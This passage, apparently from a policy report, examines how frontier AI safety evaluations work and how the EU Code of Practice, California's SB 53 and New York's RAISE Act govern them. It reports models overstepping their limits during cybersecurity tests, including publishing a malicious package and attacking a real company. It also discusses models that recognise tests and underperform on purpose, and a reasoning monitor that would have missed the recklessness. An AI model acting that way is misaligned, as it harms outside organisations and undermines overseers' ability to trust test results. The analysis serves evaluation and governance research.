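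Question format affected scores even without a scaffold. When Gringras removed the answer options, scores improved by about 5 points for bias and 20 for sycophancy. Some of this improvement may come from the scoring, since a program can read off a multiple-choice answer, but another AI model has to judge an open one.

The effect of the map-reduce scaffold also varied by model. On the sycophancy questions, it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. Averaged together, these would show a gain of only 1 point, making the scaffold look harmless.

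Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, looked more closely at the scoring. They examined five benchmarks that test whether a model will help with harmful requests. Each consists of a set of prompts and a scorer, an AI model with instructions for deciding which answers are unsafe. They tested 13 open models with every combination of prompt set and scorer. The table shows how the five scorers rated the same answers to prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark.

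| Scorer | Share of answers judged unsafe |
| --- | --- |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | about 45% |
| HarmEval | about 35% |
| HEx-PHI | about 29% |
| JailbreakBench | about 12% |

ForbiddenQuestions' own scorer counts almost any answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's checks for specific harmful details. Either rule is defensible, but a reader who sees only the percentage can't tell which one produced it. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their places whichever scorer Khan and Hadfield-Menell used. Rankings in the middle were much less stable, and one finance model ranged across nine of the 13 places.

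Neither study tested for weapons skills or self-replication, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell used fairly small models. Gringras also built much of his testing software with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models he was testing, though the map-reduce result held up when he left that model out. The studies don't establish that frontier developers' tests are equally fragile, but they give a good reason to check whether a score still holds before applying it to a new setup.

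Companies may rely on published benchmarks less than outsiders think. For *Between Rigor and Reality* (2026), Li, Tang and colleagues interviewed five people who had built safety benchmarks. Those in industry said their own safety evaluations involved trying to provoke bad behaviour and using records of real use and user complaints, but not published benchmarks. One interviewee thought companies often developed and publicised benchmarks for public relations. Another had put a benchmark online and never learned whether anyone used it.

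Li and colleagues add that the field has no settled way to retire a benchmark, whereas programmers can mark old software as obsolete. Five people, some of whom the researchers already knew, can't represent an industry. But if their experience is typical, an outdated public test could survive for years without much influence on what companies release, and those decisions would depend on tests that outsiders can't inspect.

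### Models that recognise a test

Testers want to know how a model will behave in use, but they can watch it only during tests. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 30% of real tasks of a certain kind, but it recognises nine out of ten tests as tests and does no harm in those. The testers will see harm in 3% of their trials, and running more trials will make them more confident in that wrong figure.

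Google DeepMind tests for the abilities a model would need to do this deliberately. *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* describes tests of whether a model can work out facts about its own situation and whether it can get around human oversight. The paper uses them in another argument from inability, that a model that fails these tests is very unlikely to succeed at scheming, which means pursuing a hidden goal that its developer doesn't share.

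Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a success rate of almost 100% on three situational-awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. The model's results on the other challenges were inconsistent, so it stayed below Google's alert threshold. By October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) included a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical, biological and nuclear risks. ARC did not have to address these issues when it tested GPT-4 in 2023, so the section is an addition to the template.

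A model that expects tests can also make the opposite mistake and treat the real world as one.

### When testing did the damage

In a common type of cybersecurity test, a model has to break into a fictional organisation's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Developers often run these tests without the safeguards they put on their products, because they want to measure what the model itself can do. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that this seemed low-risk because nothing inside the exercise was real.

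On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. It later found a fourth, from January. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious program in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In another, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed anything.

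Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to misbehaviour by the models, which it thought had sincerely believed everything was a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in a fuller assessment in September, after its researchers had rerun the models from various points in the incidents with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier history were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

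Anthropic concluded that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and that they pursued the task recklessly. It found no sign that they hid their actions or had goals beyond the exercise.

Anthropic's audits before release had given no warning of anything this severe, although earlier system cards had described milder cases of both problems. Anthropic had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its boundaries, but has now added one. In that exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of trials, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in about 30%.

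In the new test, the newer models acted harmfully only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the results don't show how often they would do the same on a real network. Anthropic also found that one kind of monitor, which reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's reasoning. Anthropic's newer live monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

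Better isolation would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but it can't prevent every incident, because testers sometimes want a model to have internet access to make a test more realistic. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it access.

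This case showed little sign of lock-in once people knew about the problem. Anthropic suspended all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious records, and within weeks it had new tests and stricter rules for its partners. As at Three Mile Island, a known weakness became a priority only after an accident.

### Harm inside the company and harm to users

One of the models in Anthropic's incidents was an internal research model. Release rules offer little protection against a model that a company uses only in-house. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outside auditors should therefore examine internal use, along with a company's security and how it makes safety decisions. The thresholds in the first frameworks were mostly about release, though Anthropic's framework also called for tests during training.

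Developers also use their models to build better models. A test of one model on one task is weak evidence of how much this speeds up a whole company. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on extensive access to the company. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there.

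METR has also tried to measure the effect by experiment. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which METR randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and gave them eight hours to make a program run faster. People with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This 1.8-times speed-up compares two AI models on a single task, so it doesn't show how much AI accelerates research overall. But the pilot measured what people can do with a model, which ARC's replication tests did not.

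OpenAI had looked at over-reliance on GPT-4, so the gap in covering harm to users' mental health arose later, when companies chose their release thresholds. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover addiction to AI and the encouragement of self-harm, alongside misuse and security.

Such harms are hard to turn into a test. They may build up over weeks of conversation, while many benchmarks score answers to separate prompts. Experts also disagree about what counts as harm. A researcher who had built a mental-health benchmark told Li and colleagues that even psychiatrists "struggled to identify harm". His team held group discussions and several rounds of labelling to bring its experts closer to agreement. Another interviewee thought that disagreement was part of the subject and that forcing a single answer would lose information. A pass mark chosen now could easily be premature, but without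 one, companies are likely to give these harms little weight when deciding whether to release a model.

### Deep Think and its predecessor's evaluation

Google's Deep Think is a mode in which a Gemini model uses much more computing power on a hard question. When Google launched an earlier version in August 2025, it published a separate *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*. The Decoder's *Google upgrades Gemini with Deep Think and flags early warning risks* reports that Google had done a full safety review because the model differed so much from earlier ones.

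On 12 February 2026, Google released a major update to Deep Think without any safety results. The new version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. In its framework, Google promised new evaluations whenever an update brought "a material increase in performance".

Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, asked Google about this. A spokesperson replied that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied because Deep Think ran on that model. After a further question, the company added that extra safety evaluations had confirmed the update was safe to launch. According to Mowshowitz in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google's position was that its framework did not strictly require these tests but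 that it would share them soon.

A week after the update, Google released a new model, which Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* describes as the "upgraded core intelligence" behind Deep Think's recent results. The evaluation Google had first pointed to was therefore of a different model. Gallagher concludes that people seem to have been using an unannounced frontier model for seven days.

The release was probably safe by Google's own standards, judging by the results it then published. Google had run a full evaluation, largely in Deep Think mode, and the model was below the alert thresholds for weapons, manipulation, AI research and misalignment. In cybersecurity it had passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro had, but not the critical level. Deep Think did considerably worse in cybersecurity than the ordinary mode once Google took the cost of computing into account. But the public had to take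 all this on trust for a week, and then got only brief summaries. Google had been late before. It released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card, and Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025) reports a similar complaint about that release.

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, thought the critics were missing the point. Mowshowitz quotes his argument that a model's ability now depends on how much computing people spend on each question. Anyone willing to build the software and pay for it could already get more out of existing models than Deep Think offered. Most frameworks date from about 2023, before this was so important, and Brown wanted tests to report what a model can do for a given sum, such as $1,000. (Anthropic's first policy had already set a budget of this kind for its replication tests.)

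Brown assumed that Deep Think was the old model with more computing power, which turned out to be wrong. Mowshowitz argued that even on that assumption, Google should have tested Gemini 3 Pro with an equally good system from the start if outsiders could build one. If they couldn't, Deep Think needed its own tests.

Google's reasoning was close to a 510(k) claim of equivalence, but no reviewer had to agree before the product went on sale. In April 2026, Google issued version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. The analysis *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* says the update explains more clearly when and how the company reassesses new versions of a model. EU rules have their own test for models similar to earlier ones.

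### Do uneventful releases lower the standard?

When a release like this goes well, the next shortcut becomes easier to defend. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) takes its title from a well-known explanation of the 1986 Challenger disaster. Engineers had seen damage to the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets after earlier flights, but every safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Eventually, those urging caution had to prove that a launch was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are drifting the same way. A model that passes its tests and causes no disaster seems to confirm both that it was safe and that the tests were good enough.

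A run of releases without a disaster is weaker evidence of safety than it feels. If every release carried the same risk of a disaster, 20 in a row without one would only rule out a risk above about 14% per release, with 95% confidence. The calculation also assumes that the next model is like the last 20, but developers are trying hard to make it more capable.

Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that ended in disaster: Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. As they acknowledge, such cases can show how the process works but not how often it leads to failure. The record of 2026 is mixed. Anthropic had reported mild recklessness in its models before the more serious cases came to light, which fits their argument, but its decision to treat the serious cases as a reason to change its tests does not. Barkett and colleagues recommend that companies treat earlier releases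 as "precedent rather than proof" and produce new evidence for each more capable generation. Google did this for Deep Think, but a week late.

### Harder tests and new questions

Unlike the makers of medical devices, AI developers have a reason to look for harder safety tests. Once a model passes nearly all of a dangerous-capability test, its developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model lacks a dangerous ability. This can happen quickly. Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* gives the example of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark released in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting laboratory instructions, close to human experts' 79%.

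That pressure helps explain why developers and testers have replaced so many tests since 2023. But it mostly pushes them towards harder versions of the same tests, because those are enough to keep making the same argument.

METR has done some of both. It measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the tasks behind the original measure took people eight hours or less, so METR needed longer ones. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues were using the same measure to report horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026).

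The update also included tasks that call for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and frequent critic of AI evaluations, welcomed the move towards more open-ended tests.

The UK AI Security Institute's new cybersecurity test is much harder than its old ones but measures the same kind of ability. In a December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, the institute said that both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. A model had first beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network only in April. The new network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The test is good evidence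 of what these models can do to a network, but it was not designed to measure whether a model would attack a real one that it had no permission to enter, which is the question the summer's incidents raised.

The frameworks have changed in more ways than the tests. Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* page lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) reported that the second, from February 2025, added methods for a new problem, models that might deceive people. Google has also become more cautious with at least one release. In September 2026 it withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the general public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

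Other revisions changed what happens after a test. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, as saying that the promise had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", though he did not think the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions. Gallagher sees the change as a retreat under competition. Both may be right. Testing is distorted when a company is penalized for an honest result, but removing the rule also removes a protection.

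A framework can also depend on a test that nobody has. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity. Critics said this rating required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards for models that could also work autonomously for long periods, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate.

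Elon Musk's company xAI also set a numerical limit that was still open to interpretation. Its 2025 framework ruled out releasing a model that lied more than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. A week later, Gallagher reports, xAI released a coding model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the limit did not apply to coding models.

Letting outside evaluators into the companies may do more to change what is tested, because evaluators who see internal evidence can look for problems that the developer's own tests leave out. In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff would have access much like that of employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is also investigating Anthropic's cybersecurity incidents, with access to staff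 and to records from outside the period of the incidents.

The companies still control much of what the public sees. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require redactions, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. In METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying publishing it could help other AI developers. METR still published its main conclusions about risk. It also had the right to disclose which findings depended heavily on the missing material, so readers at least know where they are relying on METR's word.

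## From company practice to law in Europe and the United States

The first frontier safety frameworks were promises by companies, which could rewrite them at any time. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have since turned parts of these frameworks into legal duties, but have mostly left the tests to developers.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose AI models to evaluate them and reduce "systemic risks", large-scale harms specific to frontier abilities. The Act gives few details, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to write the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The Commission published the Code, including its chapter on safety and security, on 10 July 2025.

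Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta isn't on the list. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The Code still matters for such a company, because the Commission draws on it when judging those alternatives, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, by the research organisation GovAI.

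The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks after its enforcement powers began (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

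### Four risks that every signatory must assess

The Code requires signatories to assess four systemic risks for every model the chapter covers. These risks resemble the dangers in the first company frameworks.

| Risk in the EU Code (July 2025) | Anthropic, September 2023 | OpenAI, December 2023 | OpenAI, since April 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents | Weapons | Weapons | Biological and chemical weapons |
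| Large-scale cyberattacks | Cyberattacks | Cybersecurity | Cybersecurity |
| Humans losing control of a model | Self-replication | Autonomy | AI self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers | Not covered | Persuasion | Not tracked |

OpenAI's 2023 list matches best, but that doesn't prove the drafters copied it. Two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Markus Anderljung, had co-written the May 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues that listed most of the same dangers, so shared authorship may explain the match just as well as copying does.

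OpenAI, one of the first companies to evaluate persuasion, dropped it from its tracked categories three months before the Code made assessing manipulation compulsory. Codification thus kept the subject in evaluations. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. The timing is consistent with the law having influenced Google, though the company may have had other reasons.

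The Code also keeps self-replication, as a possible cause of losing control, though most companies have dropped it as a separate threat.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include harm to public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy and concentration of power. The companies' release rules leave out several of these. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the most advanced abilities, and the company is the first to judge whether it is. For the four listed risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, as the 2023 frameworks did. For any other risk, it may use a different criterion if tiers don't suit.

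### Rules about testing, but no fixed test

Under the Code, each signatory sets its own risk tiers, chooses its own tests and explains to the AI Office why the remaining risk, with a safety margin, is acceptable. The Code does not prescribe a benchmark or a pass mark.

It does set demanding rules for how to test. Evaluators must try at least as hard to draw out a model's abilities as likely attackers would, and must guard against a model that deliberately does badly. They should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards and enough time to test it; the rules give 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Some testing must be open-ended, to catch behaviour nobody thought to look for. Independent outsiders must also run evaluations, unless the company searches properly and can't find qualified ones, or an exemption applies. ARC's 2023 tests of GPT-4 would fall short of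 these rules.

This resembles the FDA's special controls for AI devices, which also specify questions and methods but no minimum score. But a device maker at least has a predicate device to match. GovAI found that evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare across AI developers because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ.

### When a model resembles an earlier one

The Code's version of the predicate is a safe reference model. For each risk separately, a company may treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with that reference model.

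First, the older model has to qualify as a reference. It must either have been on the market before the Code's publication or have gone through the full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The company must know enough about the model's design and behaviour, and the Code assumes it does for its own models. There must be no other reasonable grounds to think the model's risks are unacceptable.

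The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The company does not foresee "any materially different systemic risk scenario" for the new model.
2. Its scores on relevant "light-weight benchmarks" are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. There are "no known differences" in design, abilities, tendencies, tools or safeguards that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and no other reason to think the risk has risen.

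The company must also allow a wide enough safety margin for measurement error and for anything it doesn't know about the reference model.

A model that qualifies for a given risk needs no independent external evaluation of that risk before release, and the company need not give outside evaluators free access to study it afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report and need not publish a summary of it. The company must still do its own evaluations and justify to the AI Office its claim of similarity. So the rule mostly reduces outside scrutiny, which is the part of the process most likely to catch a mistake the company has repeated.

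There is a reasonable case for testing a small, cheap model less heavily than a frontier model, because qualified evaluators have limited time. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) connects this approach to another part of the Code, under which companies run light tests throughout a model's life and more extensive ones if the results warrant them.

The rule differs from substantial equivalence for medical devices in four ways that matter.

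| | FDA's 510(k) route | The Code's rule on similar models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who decides | FDA, before sale | The company, which then reports its reasons |
| Usual comparison | Often a competitor's product | Usually the company's own model |
| Greater ability or new technology | Allowed, if it raises no different questions and data show equal safety | Mostly rules the exemption out |
| If the older product turns out to be unsafe | It may remain a link in the chain | The company has six months to find another reference or complete the missing steps |

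The last row addresses the fault in the ancestry of DePuy's hip implant.

The Code accepts models from before July 2025 as references, much as US device law accepts devices from before 28 May 1976 as predicates. A company can therefore rely on a model that never went through the Code's full assessment. The harm is limited because the exemption mainly covers models no more capable than the reference, and models from mid-2025 are far less capable than current frontier models.

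The Code is less clear about whether a model that used the exemption can become the reference for the next one. It describes such a model as having "exempted and/or reduced parts" of the full assessment, which suggests it can't. A company could argue that the exemption is part of the assessment's rules, so a model that used it has still completed the process. If the company is right, increases that might each look minor could add up. If ten successive models each scored 3% higher than the last, the tenth would score about 34% above the original.

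### One successor under both tests

Suppose a developer has fully assessed Model A and now wants to release Model B, which is cheaper to run. B can also work unattended for days and keep notes between sessions. The developer tests both on four benchmarks of 400 questions each, where a higher score means greater dangerous ability.

| Risk | Model A | Model B | Does B qualify under the Code? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
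| Weapons | 62% | 50% | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | 70% | 78% | No |
| Manipulation | 55% | 55% | Doubtful |
| Loss of control | 48% | 47% | No |

On weapons, B is clearly less capable, and none of its new features suggests another way to cause harm, so the developer can skip the outside evaluators. But an eight-point rise on cyberattacks would be hard to call minor.

The manipulation scores look identical, but with 400 questions the difference between two models has a margin of error of about 7 points, if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. B could therefore be several points more manipulative than A. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take roughly 4,800 questions, which would not be a very light-weight test. Comparing the models' answers question by question would help, but the developer would still need a reason to think that 400 questions were enough.

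On loss of control, B scores slightly lower than A but still fails, because working alone for days creates a new scenario. The benchmark may not measure this at all. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025), which examines whether benchmarks can show compliance with the Code, notes that some of what a model can do in practice comes from interacting with its interface and users. A quiz given to the model alone would miss B's memory and its long unattended runs. Detecting the difference therefore depends mainly on the first and third conditions, which rely on what the developer foresees.

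Suppose B were a medical device and A its predicate. Both have the same intended use, helping people with general tasks. The developer would argue, as ScreenPoint did when it compared breast software with wrist software, that the main risks are of the same kind and raise no different questions. If FDA agreed, B's higher cyber score would not prevent clearance as long as better safeguards made B as safe as A overall. But FDA might decide that days of unattended work do raise a different question. The whole product would then need a fuller review, including the parts where it is plainly no worse than A.

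The European rule is stricter about growing abilities and more precise about which risks need fresh testing. The FDA's rule has the advantage that the maker must persuade someone else before selling the product.

Under the Code, a material change in a model's abilities, including one from extra computing power, is one example of grounds for a new report. If the change is deliberate, the company must finish the full assessment before release. So if Google's Deep Think update of February 2026 was a material change, pointing to the evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro would not have been enough. But Google, a signatory, could have sent the new assessment to the AI Office without publishing it that week, and the AI Office did not yet have enforcement powers.

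### The California Report and path dependence

In September 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier AI safety, and asked a group of academics for advice. The following June, the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which argues that early technical and policy choices "can create enduring path dependencies" and that safety is easier to build in at the start.

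Their main evidence for this is the early internet, and the example holds up fairly well. The 1982 standard for sending email had no way to check who sent a message, and engineers have been adding checks ever since. The internet's original address system also had too few addresses. Engineers published a replacement in 1995, but thirty years later only about half of Google's users were connecting through it. The flaw and the remedy were both public all that time, so this is lock-in in the strict sense.

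But the same history includes a quick switch. On 1 January 1983, the US Defense Department made the computers on ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, adopt a new set of communication rules. The network had only a few hundred computers, and one authority could order the change. The example therefore supports acting while a network is small, or keeping an authority that can make everyone switch later, as much as getting the first choice right.

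The report's cases from consumer products and energy are weaker evidence on this point. By its own summary, they mainly show the value of using industry's expertise while checking its safety claims independently. Bommasani and colleagues also want officials to be able to revise thresholds and even change the metrics behind them. That is sensible because, as they also observe, AI evaluation lacks a rigorous science. If early rules tend to last and nobody yet knows which tests work, a legislature should be careful about writing a test into law.

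### California and New York

The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes the bill as an attempt to implement the report's advice, with a "very light-touch approach" based on transparency. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework. According to CalMatters' digest of the bill, the framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers* (2025) lists the other main duties as publishing a report before making a new model available, sending risk assessments to the state's emergency office and reporting critical safety incidents.

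The law specifies which kinds of disaster a developer must consider, but not the tests, the thresholds or the level of acceptable risk. It covers incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. These correspond to three of the EU's four risks. The law omits the fourth, manipulation.

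California law makes no formal allowance for Model B's resemblance to Model A. The developer would have to publish a report on B as a new model, but the law prescribes no particular test, so the developer could say that it had relied on A's results. If the developer called B a modified version of A, it would have to publish a report only if the modification was substantial. Under the law, the developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

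A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. This gives developers some reason to keep their published promises, but also a reason to keep those promises modest. A company that promises ten tests and runs nine may have broken the law, even though it did more testing than a company that complied by promising one test and running it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* quotes Newsom's hope that the law would be a blueprint for other states, and New York came close to using it as one. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was still pending when Bommasani and colleagues described it as one of several state bills that would combine published safety protocols with annual third-party audits. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it much closer to SB 53. It takes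 effect on 1 January 2027.

New York creates a state office to oversee developers and gives them 72 hours to report safety incidents, compared with California's usual 15 days. Like California, it lets developers choose their tests, so Model B's developer would have about the same freedom there. Because the laws match, companies don't have to write two frameworks. California's choice to require disclosure rather than particular tests has spread to a second state before anyone has had much time to see how well it works.

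### A federal test that outsiders can't read

The federal government took a different approach in an executive order of 2 June 2026. *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance* (Cameron, 2026) reports that the order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release. The order focuses on models with strong hacking abilities. According to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026), access is voluntary, and the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch. Agencies keep any powers they have under other laws, such as export controls.

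Thirty days is only slightly longer than the 20 business days that the EU Code describes as appropriate for most evaluations. It could be enough for one careful round of testing, if the government has access for the whole period and already knows which tests it wants to run.

The White House finalized a framework for testing AI models in August but hadn't released it by September, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published hacking test could help attackers, and developers could train their models to pass it. But the government could publish its general methods and how it interprets results without revealing the questions. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposed ways to strengthen the order, arguing that people should not have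 to accept AI's results on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

A secret test can still become a template, because officials can reuse it for every later model and developers who have seen it can prepare for it. Independent researchers, the people most likely to point out a blind spot, can't see the test.

### Which means of revision have been used

The EU Code has several ways to keep up with the science. The AI Office will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the first review is due by July 2027. As of September 2026, the Commission's page on the Code mentioned no revised version. The drafters had also asked for emergency updates that could take effect at once in very rare cases. In their statement, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also worried that staff at the AI Office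 were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to follow developments at the frontier and work out what they meant for the Office.

A revision won't bind the signatories automatically. The Commission will invite them to sign the new text, and they can decline or withdraw. They would still have to comply with the AI Act, which gives the Commission some leverage, but that leverage is weaker than the order that switched ARPANET to a new protocol in a day.

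So far the AI Office has relied on interpreting the Code rather than changing its text. At a meeting with signatories in July 2026, it discussed clauses that let a developer go ahead with a riskier model because a competitor has released something unsafe. It said companies should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with safeguards, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). In October the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), which includes a detailed checklist for dividing responsibility for risk inside a company.

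The Code's requirements can also change without anyone rewriting the text, because evaluations must be "at least state-of-the-art". If researchers invent a much better test, a company that keeps using the old one may fall out of compliance. The new test can also be grounds for reassessing a model already on the market, if it materially undermines the company's case that the model is safe. The older regimes had nothing as strong. Pulse oximeter makers could keep citing old clearances for years after researchers found the flaw in the test.

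How well this works depends on who decides what the state of the art is. The Code defines best practice as the methods "accepted amongst providers" of such models as the best, and the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology that goes beyond best practice. Under these definitions, companies set the initial standard and outsiders can raise it. The AI Office will have to settle disagreements between them, but no published enforcement decision appears to have done so yet.

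California requires developers to update their frameworks every year (ZwillGen 2025). The state's Department of Technology must also recommend changes to the law's definitions annually, starting by 1 January 2027. Company frameworks have changed often since 2023, so the requirement to update them may be easy to meet, and it doesn't oblige developers to make their tests harder.

### Flexibility and who sets the bar

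Legislators had good reason not to write specific tests into law, because a duty to use good methods should stay useful for longer. If the EU had mandated a biology benchmark such as LAB-Bench in 2024, companies might still be reporting scores that had become meaningless. The nuclear industry's 17% oxidation limit has remained in place for years after the evidence stopped supporting it.

The drawback is that developers choose the tiers, the tests and the argument that the result is good enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the AI Office is enforcing definitions that providers partly wrote themselves, and that providers don't have to disclose choices such as when to stop testing. This is somewhat overstated for companies that signed the Code, which must keep a record of key decisions and justify their methods if the AI Office asks, but the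 public sees none of this. She proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them, which would partly solve GovAI's problem of results that nobody can compare.

Flexible rules also don't guarantee varied practice. In August, METR (2025) released ready-made wording for companies that need a framework under the Code, including a section on similarly safe or safer models. METR put the text in the public domain and warned that it does not necessarily represent its idea of a perfect framework. A small company with a deadline may well copy the text anyway. The company would probably end up with a better framework than it would have written alone, but with the same omissions as every other company that copied the text.

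Self-set standards look riskiest in the exemption for similar models, because the company itself decides to go without the outside evaluators who might correct its judgement. A company that uses the exemption for every risk need not publish a summary, so the public may not learn that no independent evaluator tested the model. The AI Office could easily fix this by requiring companies to disclose each use of the exemption and having outside evaluators test a random sample of the exempted models.

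## Standards bodies: writing AI test methods before the science is settled

When a law requires good testing without describing the tests, a standards body often describes them. Its members have to decide how much evidence they need before standardizing a method. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) once set password rules with hardly any evidence, and took 14 years to reverse them.

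### The password rules of 2003

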